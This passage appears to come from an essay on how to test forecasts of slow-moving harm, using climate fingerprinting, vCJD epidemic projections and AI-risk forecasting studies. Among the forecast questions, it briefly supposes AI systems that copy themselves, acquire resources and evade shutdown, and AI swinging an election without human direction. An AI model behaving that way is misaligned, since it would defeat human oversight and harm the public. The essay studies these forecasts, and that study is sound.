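Their test also compared the measurements with the climate's internal variability, not with the effects of a brighter sun, so warming throughout the troposphere could score high whatever caused it. To rule out the sun, researchers had to examine temperatures above the troposphere.

### Cooling in the upper stratosphere

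Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional Stratospheric Contribution to Human Fingerprints on Atmospheric Temperature*, were the first to include the upper stratosphere in a fingerprint study. Between 1986 and 2022, temperatures changed as follows:

| Approximate height | Total change |
|---|---|
| 45 km | −2.22°C |
| 38 km | −1.95°C |
| 30 km | −1.75°C |
| 19 km | −0.56°C |
| 5.6 km | +0.71°C |
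| 3.1 km | +0.82°C |

Manabe and Wetherald had predicted this profile 56 years earlier, including the stronger cooling at greater heights. The three highest layers cooled by more than ten times the typical natural variation in the models. Including these layers increased the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold. On average, the models predicted too much cooling above and too much warming below. These errors matter for estimating future warming, but they don't make a brighter sun a better explanation for the cooling of the stratosphere.

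The ozone layer has begun to recover since governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that destroy it, which allows a further test of what is cooling the stratosphere. If ozone loss were the main cause at every height, the cooling should have weakened at every height. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) report in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that it weakened in the lower stratosphere, but that strong cooling continued higher up. They also say that a recent US Department of Energy review was factually incorrect in claiming that the satellite measurements disagree with the models.

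A signal of human-caused climate change may have been present long before anyone could look for it. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, imagined that scientists in 1860 had modern instruments and models. Those scientists could have detected cooling in the upper stratosphere by about 1885, or by 1894 if they could measure only the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. Carbon dioxide rose by 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024, according to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*. In the study's simulations, the warming of the troposphere didn't become detectable until the second half of the twentieth century.

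The historian James Fleming objected that such counterfactual history is merely entertaining (*Counterfactual history*, 2025). He compared it to giving the Confederacy modern weapons in the American Civil War, and pointed out that scientists of the time lacked both the measurements and the understanding of radiant heat. He is right that nobody in 1885 could have detected the change. But the result still shows that latency depends partly on what people measure, since the same process could be detectable within 25 years in one place and take a century to detect in another.

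### The complaint that any weather confirms it

Critics often complain that people take any weather, including heat waves, blizzards, droughts and floods, as proof of global warming. The complaint is fair when someone explains each event afterwards and never asks how likely it would have been without the warming.

A forecast that warming will bring both heavier downpours and drought can still be tested if one mechanism has different effects in different places and forecasters say where to expect them. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which can make downpours heavier, but it also dries out soil faster. In 1981 Hansen and colleagues named North America and central Asia as places where drought-prone regions could form. They also expected the Northwest Passage, the sea route through the Canadian Arctic, to open. If the ice there had thickened for decades, that would have been evidence against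 their forecast.

Climate scientists have sometimes come close to counting observations that matched their models as support while excusing those that didn't. Wigley and Barnett called stronger winter warming in the far north broadly consistent with the models. Summers and autumns there had cooled since the 1930s, but they wrote that such mismatches had little bearing on detection, because temperatures in the region varied so much and the models were unreliable about regional detail. These were good reasons, but they applied equally to the winter warming. Wigley and Barnett could fairly use them because they didn't claim that the winter warming was a detection either.

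Wider error margins can also make a theory harder to refute. *Stratospheric temperature trends* (2011) describes an earlier review which found that models and measurements of the troposphere agreed within their uncertainties. The estimated uncertainties had grown over time, partly because researchers had discovered more problems with the instruments. The wider margins may well have been more realistic, but agreement within them was weaker evidence for the models than agreement within narrow margins would have been.

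The slower warming of the early 2000s shows how scientists can explain an awkward observation without making their theory untestable. Some blamed errors in the surface measurements, others an ordinary fluctuation, and others a combination of natural variability and outside influences. Santer and colleagues (2017) worked out what should follow from these explanations. If the surface data were wrong, for example, independent satellite measurements should show little slowdown. The satellite measurements did show a slowdown, so surface errors couldn't be the whole explanation.

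Detecting warming globally also doesn't justify confident claims about every region. According to *Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution* (2026), current models fail to reproduce the cooling of the Southern Ocean and a patch of the North Atlantic. Anyone who uses those models to attribute a particular season's weather in such a place to greenhouse gases needs further evidence.

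### What made the test possible

Climate scientists had a measured baseline. By the 1880s, thermometers covered enough of the world for Hansen and colleagues to estimate the average global temperature from then on, and satellites have measured the atmosphere since the late 1970s. Forecasters of a slow AI failure have decades of figures on wages and the labour share, but none on how much control people have over their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues admit that reference points for this are missing.

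Scientists could also test the physics separately from the trend they wanted to explain. Hansen and colleagues checked the greenhouse effect against the surface temperatures of Mars and Venus. They also checked their model's response to a short disturbance, the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Indonesia. The model produced a cooling of 0.1 to 0.2°C, about what the measurements suggested. Economists have models too, but nobody has an equivalent of the laws of radiation for how a government will treat citizens whose work it no longer needs.

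The simulated world without the cause is the hardest part of the climate method to replace. Nobody can simulate 7,200 years of modern society without AI to see how often lobbying, distrust and misleading statistics increase on their own. Researchers can measure how much the labour share varied before firms adopted AI, much as Hansen and colleagues estimated noise from the previous century's temperatures. They can also compare institutions that adopt AI with those that don't, but if AI changes prices, laws and politics everywhere, the institutions without it will be affected too and will no longer show what would have happened in its absence.

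## Forecasts of the human form of mad cow disease

In 1996, British epidemiologists had to forecast how many people would die from the human form of mad cow disease, which is fatal. The toll might have been a few dozen or hundreds of thousands. People already infected could still feel well, and the government had to decide what to do long before anyone could count the deaths. Climate scientists, by contrast, could measure the warming while they argued about its cause.

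### Cattle, beef and an unknown delay

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. The probable cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. Peter Smith explains in *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* (2003) that cattle caught BSE from feed made partly from the waste parts of other cattle. The UK banned this feed for cattle in 1988, but cattle usually fell ill four or five years after infection, so the number of sick animals kept rising into the early 1990s. A farmer who judged the ban by the number of sick cattle in 1990 would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

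Most infected cattle went to slaughter at about two years old, before they showed signs of disease. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, estimated that only about one infected animal in five became a confirmed case and about 750,000 infected animals entered the human food supply in Great Britain.

Experts at first thought BSE was unlikely to infect humans, because people had for centuries eaten sheep with scrapie, a similar disease, without evident harm. The government nevertheless banned cattle brain and spinal cord from food, and in 1990 it set up a unit to watch for changes in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human brain disease that mostly affects people over 60. In 1995 doctors diagnosed CJD in two teenagers. By the spring of 1996 they had found ten cases of what they called variant CJD (vCJD), and the government announced a possible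 link with BSE.

Nobody knew how long vCJD took to develop. Researchers asked patients' relatives what the patients had eaten, but found no marked differences from the diets of healthy people, since most of the population had eaten beef products.

### How a few deaths can fit a vast epidemic

The number of deaths at any time depends on the final toll and on how much of it has already happened:

deaths so far = eventual deaths × fraction of them whose incubation has ended

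If 30 people have died and they make up 30% of all eventual deaths, the final toll will be 30 / 0.30 = 100. If they make up 0.05%, it will be 30 / 0.0005 = 60,000. A count of 30 fits both totals equally well. Ghani and colleagues found the same pattern among modelled epidemics that matched the real deaths. The small epidemics tended to have short incubation times, while the large epidemics tended to have long, variable incubation times.

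Later counts can separate the two. In an invented example, everyone catches the disease in the same year, incubation times follow a bell curve, and nobody dies of anything else first. The average incubation is 12 years in the small epidemic and 40 in the large one. Choosing the spread of each curve so that both cause 30 deaths within ten years gives these running totals:

| Years since infection | Deaths if the final toll is 100 | Deaths if the final toll is 60,000 |
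|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 12 | 50 | 64 |
| 15 | 78 | 183 |
| 20 | 98 | about 850 |

Between years 10 and 12, the small epidemic should cause about 20 deaths and the large one about 34. If deaths vary randomly around the expected number, a count of 20 is about thirty times as probable under the small epidemic as under the large one. Over the next three years the expected numbers are 28 and about 120, so there would be hardly any doubt left about which epidemic was happening.

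Someone committed to a forecast of a vast epidemic could still match the 50 deaths at year 12 by assuming an even longer incubation period and a higher toll. A fall in yearly deaths would be harder to match, because deaths should go on rising for decades if nearly all the victims are still incubating the disease. Ghani and colleagues wrote that until the epidemic had clearly peaked, nobody could work out the incubation period from the number of cases alone.

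### The forecasts and what happened

In January 1997, when there were only 14 known cases, the statistician Simon Cousens presented a forecast to the press. Leff described in BioWorld a public fear that these cases were the start of an enormous epidemic. The Independent reported new forecasts, co-written by Smith, that put the likely toll between 1,000 and 10,000, perhaps over thirty years.

Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson and their colleagues used a method called back-calculation, which had also helped researchers to estimate the size of the AIDS epidemic. They combined the estimated number of infected cattle eaten each year with many possible incubation times and infection rates, and kept the combinations that fitted the deaths so far. Their upper limits fell as the data came in:

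| Data up to the end of | vCJD deaths that year | Upper limit on the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 10 | over a million |
| 1999 | 15 | about 140,000 |
| 2000 | 28 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | 20 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 17 | 540 |

The last three limits cover only future deaths, which makes little difference at this scale. The limit fell even after deaths nearly doubled in 2000, presumably because the largest projected epidemics would have required deaths to rise even faster. It fell by a much larger proportion once deaths started to decline.

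The victims' ages also helped forecasters. The median age at death was about 28. If young people had simply fallen ill sooner than everyone else, older patients should have followed and raised the average age. It barely changed, which suggested that young people had been more exposed or more susceptible, and therefore that fewer people were at high risk.

The forecast that drew the most attention came in August 2000 and covered people with one genetic type. Everyone has two copies of the prion protein gene, and at one position each copy codes for either methionine (M) or valine (V). All the patients tested by then had two M copies (MM), as do about 40% of the population. HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000) gives a range of 63 to 136,000 cases for this group, from more than five million combinations of assumptions. The total exceeded 6,000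 only if the average incubation period was about as long as a human life.

According to FWi's *CJD toll likely to be lower* (2000), the same researchers had calculated in January 2000 that another year of cases at no more than the then-current rate would reduce their maximum to 14,000. Deaths rose instead, and their maximum stayed well above 14,000.

Other groups expected fewer deaths. In *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, d'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001) found that the data fitted anything from a few hundred infections to several million. But several million infections fitted only if the average incubation period was much longer than a human lifespan, in which case most infected people would die of something else first. The disease would therefore kill several thousand people at most. A French team led by Alain-Jacques Valleron assumed that children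 under 15 were the most susceptible and that incubation took about 17 years. Innovations Report's *BSE's epidemic proportions* gives their forecast as about 205 victims, with a 95% chance of no more than 403. Cousens said he was surprised that they could be so certain.

By 2003, Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues had reduced their best estimate to 40 future deaths, with a 95% range of 9 to 540 (*Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*). By the end of 2002, 121 people in the UK had died. The UK total is now 178 cases, so 57 people have died since then.

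Valleron's team came closest to the final number among the early forecasters. This gives some support to their assumptions about age and incubation, but one success can't show that so narrow a range was justified in 2001, when deaths had only just begun to fall.

### Testing stored appendices

Researchers could look for vCJD infections without waiting for people to fall ill. Abnormal prion protein builds up in the appendix and tonsils before it reaches the brain, and hospitals keep samples of the appendices that surgeons remove. Researchers could test these samples anonymously for the protein.

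In *Assessment of the prevalence of vCJD through testing tonsils and appendices*, Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues calculated in advance what testing 1,000 samples could show. If the test could detect infection during the last three-quarters of the incubation period, one positive would mean at least 800 cases, and three or more would mean at least 21,000. Finding no positives would mean only that there would be fewer than 870,000 cases, so it would have offered little reassurance.

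The first 3,170 samples all tested negative. Ghani and colleagues calculated that this cut their upper limit from about 140,000 cases to 80,000 if the test worked in the last three-quarters of the incubation period. If it worked only in the last half, the result added no information. They had very little evidence about which assumption was right. One patient's appendix had tested positive three years before symptoms, and another's had tested negative about ten years before.

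Larger surveys did find positives, as Gill, Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices*, report:

| Whose tissue | Samples | Positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| operations in 1995–1999 | 12,674 | 3 | 1 in 4,000 |
| operations in 2000–2012, people born 1941–1985 | 32,441 | 16 | 1 in 2,000 |
| operations before 1980, or people born since 1996 | 29,516 | 7 | 1 in 4,200 |

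A rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean about 30,000 carriers in a population of 60 million, compared with 178 known cases. According to Medical Xpress (2009), calculations from the cases up to 2004 predicted 10 to 190 more, while calculations from the tissue predicted 520 to 13,000. Fewer than 60 more have occurred.

*Projections of the future course of the primary vCJD epidemic* (Clarke and Ghani, 2005) tested two explanations for the gap. One was that many infected people might never fall ill, in which case few deaths were still to come. The other was that people with other genetic types might also be susceptible but take longer to develop the disease. This could multiply the number of cases by up to five, but it still couldn't account for so many carriers. Under either explanation, the positive results could still be due to BSE, but the expected number of deaths differs, so later death counts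 could help to choose between them.

For the third survey, which served as a control, Gill and colleagues chose people who should have had almost no exposure to BSE, either because surgeons had removed their appendices before the cattle epidemic or because they were born after the strictest food controls began. To show a difference from the second survey, they needed to find at most about two positives in 20,000 samples. They found seven in 29,516, and the difference was not statistically significant.

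Perhaps a small share of people have this protein in their appendix whether or not they ate infected beef. If so, a positive sample is only weak evidence of exposure to BSE. Even if the measured rates are exactly right, positives were only about twice as common in the exposed group, so the test that had seemed to reveal thousands of hidden infections has a weak likelihood ratio. Alternatively, exposure to BSE may have begun in the 1970s and continued into the late 1990s.

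Extending the period of exposure had some independent support, although doing so after positives appeared in the control group looks like an attempt to save the theory. Earlier models had suggested that cattle were infected years before anyone identified BSE, and some cattle born after 1996 developed it. All seven positives also came from people close to the main period of exposure, but this pattern could easily be chance. Gill and colleagues found neither explanation entirely satisfactory, and said that a large survey of people with no exposure would be needed to establish whether there is a natural background rate. They also thought that perhaps none of the carriers would ever develop symptoms.

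### A different genetic type

In 2016 a British patient with one methionine and one valine copy (MV) died of vCJD. The patient had probably eaten the infected meat more than 25 years earlier. This was the first case that pathologists had confirmed in an MV patient. About 60% of the population is MV or VV, so the death raised the possibility of a second wave among people who had seemed safe.

Forecasters had good reason to take this possibility seriously, because they already knew of other prion diseases with very long incubation periods. Kuru spread among people in Papua New Guinea who ate their dead at funerals, and some patients elsewhere caught CJD from contaminated growth hormone. In both diseases, people with the MV type have sometimes fallen ill 40 or more years after infection. The idea of a long incubation was therefore based on evidence from other diseases and was not just a guess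 to explain why nobody had died yet.

*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) is the latest official forecast, written by a group that the government's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens set up. The group tried many combinations of incubation time and susceptibility for people without the MM genotype, and gave more weight to those that made a single case in 2016 likely. It estimated a 48% chance of no more UK cases, an average of 2.7 more cases, and about a 5% chance of ten or more. The average rose to 6.6 when the group assumed that extremely long incubation times were more common.

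The forecast's worst plausible scenario has 65 more cases, with a peak in the 2030s, and assumes an average incubation of about 45 years. It can be tested well before the peak because it also implies five or six cases between 2024 and 2026. About three were expected by September 2025, but there were none, an outcome with a probability of about 5% in that scenario. The probability of three full years without a case would be about 0.4%.

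This reasoning works only if doctors recognise the cases. The MV patient's illness looked more like ordinary CJD, and only an examination of the brain can settle the diagnosis. Roberts and colleagues report that the share of suspected CJD patients who have an autopsy has fallen from 70–80% to below 10% in about two decades. If doctors missed half the cases, the probability of three years without a diagnosis in the worst scenario would be about 6% instead of 0.4%. Roberts and colleagues thought it highly implausible that doctors had missed more than four cases in the past. Allowing for up to four raised their average forecast only to 4.9.

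### Whether the wide ranges were a fault

The forecast range of 63 to 136,000 accurately reflected how little epidemiologists knew. The same deaths were consistent with very different epidemics, and narrowing the range would have required an assumption about incubation that nobody could yet check. The range also contained the eventual number. Ingham (2003), reporting for Agence France-Presse, recalled that epidemiologists had caused alarm in 2000 when they admitted how little they knew.

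The range's weakness was that it showed which totals were possible but not how probable each was, so readers could easily mistake its upper end for a prediction. In 2001, Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* described the researchers as estimating a toll "closer to 136,000". The condition that any toll above 6,000 required an incubation period as long as a human life was more informative but much less memorable.

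The forecasters made a clearer mistake later, at the low end of the range. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) included other genetic types and infection through blood transfusion. Roberts and colleagues give the resulting forecast as 390 future cases, with a 95% range of 84 to 3,000. Fewer than ten people in the UK have died of vCJD since then. The forecast covers decades and its period isn't over, but its lower limit now looks far too high. Garske and Ghani had good reasons to reconsider whether the epidemic could be large, but weaker reasons to almost rule out a very small one.

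None of these forecasts was self-sealing, because years with few deaths lowered the largest totals. A forecaster could have made one self-sealing by insisting on 60,000 deaths and assuming a longer incubation every year to explain why they hadn't happened. By 2025, some 36 years after exposure peaked, there had been 178 cases, so the forecaster would have had to claim that only 0.3% of the victims had fallen ill. The forecaster would also have had to explain why deaths peaked in 2000 and then almost stopped, perhaps by inventing a second group of victims with a much longer incubation. Every negative appendix could have been blamed on an insensitive test, and every positive one counted as a future death.

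Even this excuse would eventually have stopped working. D'Aignaux and colleagues showed that once the average incubation exceeds a human lifetime, a longer incubation means fewer deaths. The people who ate the most dangerous beef are also growing old, and once they have all died, no one can still fall ill from it.

A slow AI failure scenario has no such natural end, because new people and institutions keep starting to use AI. A believer who hasn't set a deadline can always say that the important exposure was recent.

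Forecasters could still look for the hidden stage directly, as the appendix surveys did. They could pick government agencies at random and check whether staff can still overrule the AI systems they depend on, or do the work without them for a week. As with the appendices, failures would mean little without a control group, which here would be agencies that don't use AI.

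## Opposed AI forecasters asked what would change their minds

Unlike epidemiologists who disagreed about vCJD, people who disagree about AI catastrophe have no annual death count to test their forecasts against, so researchers have asked them which events would change their minds. If early evidence can distinguish between their views, they should be able to name some of it.

### A study of 22 forecasters

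In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The two groups disagreed widely about the danger from AI and hardly persuaded each other. The institute tried again with fewer people in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

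Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI. Most of these were safety researchers or generalists whom staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended or approved. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

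The forecasters estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

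### Scoring a question

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 events, nearly all of which people could check by 2030. For the most promising ones, each forecaster gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these to work out what probability of catastrophe the forecaster should give if the event didn't happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect question with two invented people. Alice gives catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they should agree almost completely.

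Real pairs were nothing like this. Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a worried participant (both names are pseudonyms), considered whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, before knowing | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if the event happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
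| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The gap grows if the event happens and shrinks if it doesn't. To weight the two results, the researchers combined Blake's and Yael's chances of the event into a single figure of about 22%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

which is one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that the study used for its scores, the question should remove about 5% of their disagreement.

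Even that small narrowing depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the event is. If Blake had also given it 31.5%, the expected gap would be 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 ≈ 22.7, the same as at the start. A person's expected later belief must equal their present one, so if two people give an event the same probability, neither can expect news of it to bring them closer together.

### What the best questions could settle

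The question that Blake and Yael considered was the best the study found. It was the most useful one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, and no other question was the most useful for more than seven. These are the two groups' median answers to some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Worried: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
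|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
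| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

A finding that AI could evade shutdown would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the case where there is no such finding and the worried forecasters become slightly less worried. They were willing to count uneventful years as evidence against their own view, which someone with a self-sealing belief would not do.

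Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The median sceptic would give no weight to the five alignment researchers, who included Christiano, Ngo and Shah. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group could be slow to respond to evidence they have all seen.

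Participants also disagreed about what an event would mean. Ten of the 22 thought that world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. The worried group was split six to five, so whether or not the growth came, some of them could say it supported their fears without contradicting themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found something similar in a larger analysis of arguments about existential risk from AI. About 40% of the root disagreements were about causal models, meaning what leads to what, compared with 26% about forecasts and 19% about facts.

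The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The median probability was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450, although three sceptics said this would never happen.

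That last question comes closest to a slow AI failure story, and the answers show that part of the disagreement is about timing. Someone who expects humans to lose their position in 2450 has no more reason to expect signs of it today than someone who believes in a slow failure. Some participants also didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

### A question that events have already answered

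Most of the questions have a 2030 deadline, and several depend on polls or panels that nobody can consult before then. One question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or an open problem on David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list, and it seems to have been answered already. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Under the study's rules, a panel still has to agree that the AI supplied key pieces of the solution.

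Both groups had thought this unlikely, though the sceptics considered it twice as likely as the worried group did. Judging by their earlier answers, it should hardly affect either group's view of catastrophe. There appears to be no published follow-up showing whether any of the 22 has changed their view. The journal version of the study, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, came out before the proof.

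There are good reasons to doubt that the forecasters would react as they predicted. They spent no more than ten minutes on most questions. The worried group's median forecast of catastrophe after two increasingly deadly or costly AI accidents was 37% when they considered the question for ten minutes, but 17% when they spent about an hour on it, lower than their starting forecast. Worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, although a few had changed their forecasts during the project because of growing political attention. With only 22 people, many differences in rank between questions could be due to chance.

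### Both sides expect the near future to look ordinary

Another attempt began with two publications from April 2025. One, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and colleagues also expect a fairly ordinary period first, although theirs is not a slow AI failure scenario. They tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", and 2027 was their most likely year, with median dates somewhat later.

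The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. They argue that even very capable AI will change society gradually because people and organisations need time to adopt it.

Members of both teams met at a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world at the start of that year would probably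 still look "basically like it does today". The *AI 2027* authors said they agreed "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035.

An early stage that looks like ordinary social problems therefore lets both sides keep their views. If 2028 is uneventful, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that technology spreads slowly, and the *AI 2027* team can say that strong AGI isn't due yet. Blake and Yael's arithmetic applies here too, because events that both teams consider equally likely can't be expected to bring their views closer. Barnett and colleagues demanded early predictions from people who fear AI, but sceptics also find it hard to name early events that only their own view predicts.

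Narayanan and Kapoor have been careful not to claim weak evidence as support. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had moved towards their view because the model GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood the view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would hardly be evidence against their view. They had also agreed that AI might soon reach top scores on most existing tests, but denied that this would make the underlying jobs easy to automate.

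They accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

The two teams also agreed that AI in early 2029 would not be able to discover new science independently, and both may be wrong. The prediction already looks doubtful after the Riemann proof, even allowing for Alpoge's part in it. If it fails, both teams would be embarrassed, but the *AI 2027* team slightly less so, because it had only barely accepted the timetable.

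### The forecasts that changed in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In the months after publication, its forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecasts hardly changed in August.

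On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less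 than 4%.

The forecasters wrote down a probability, saw something they had thought very unlikely, and changed their minds within days. They also published possible reasons why their model had been wrong. This suggests that their beliefs about AI can change in response to evidence.

The evidence was less solid than the size of the change might suggest. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult the tests were assumed to be. At the low end, AI would have sped up progress by less than a tenth. METR also called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report left out the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration.

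### From capabilities to control

METR's measurements of how fast AI was improving are weak evidence about whether people are losing control of their institutions. Lifland and colleagues also argue that companies are not on track to make such powerful AI safe, but the speed of research is not evidence for that claim. A forecaster could update correctly on every new measurement of capabilities and still hold a self-sealing belief about how AI will affect human influence.

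Faster AI progress could count against a slow failure scenario, as one co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* accepted. If the new dates are right, there may not be time for institutions to drift away from human control over decades. A believer in the scenario could reply that the same drift will happen sooner, but should then say how quickly institutions can hand over their decisions.

On the same day as the revision, the sceptics Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation to study what holds back AI's effects on society. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do, and they want evidence on both self-improving AI and the speed of adoption. Evidence on adoption could also help to test slow failure stories, which depend on its speed.

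The 2023 study offers less help because its questions had to be scorable, mostly by 2030. They cover capabilities, accidents, laws and expert opinion. The question closest to human control is whether AI will intentionally swing an election without human direction. The catastrophe participants were forecasting also excludes a world where everyone is alive and rich but nobody can overrule AI.

Researchers could use the same method on questions about control. In an invented example, a believer gives a slow AI failure story a 40% chance and a critic gives it 5%. They agree to test whether most government agencies in a random sample can work for a week without their AI systems. Both think there is a 70% chance that most of the agencies will fail the test if the story is true, and a 30% chance if it is false.

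If most agencies fail, the believer should move to 61% and the critic to 11%. If most pass, they should move to 22% and 2%. With the study's weighting, the expected gap falls from 35 points to about 32, roughly a tenth. Even a test that both sides accepted as fair would leave most of their disagreement in place, so the 5% reduction from the study's best question is better than it sounds.
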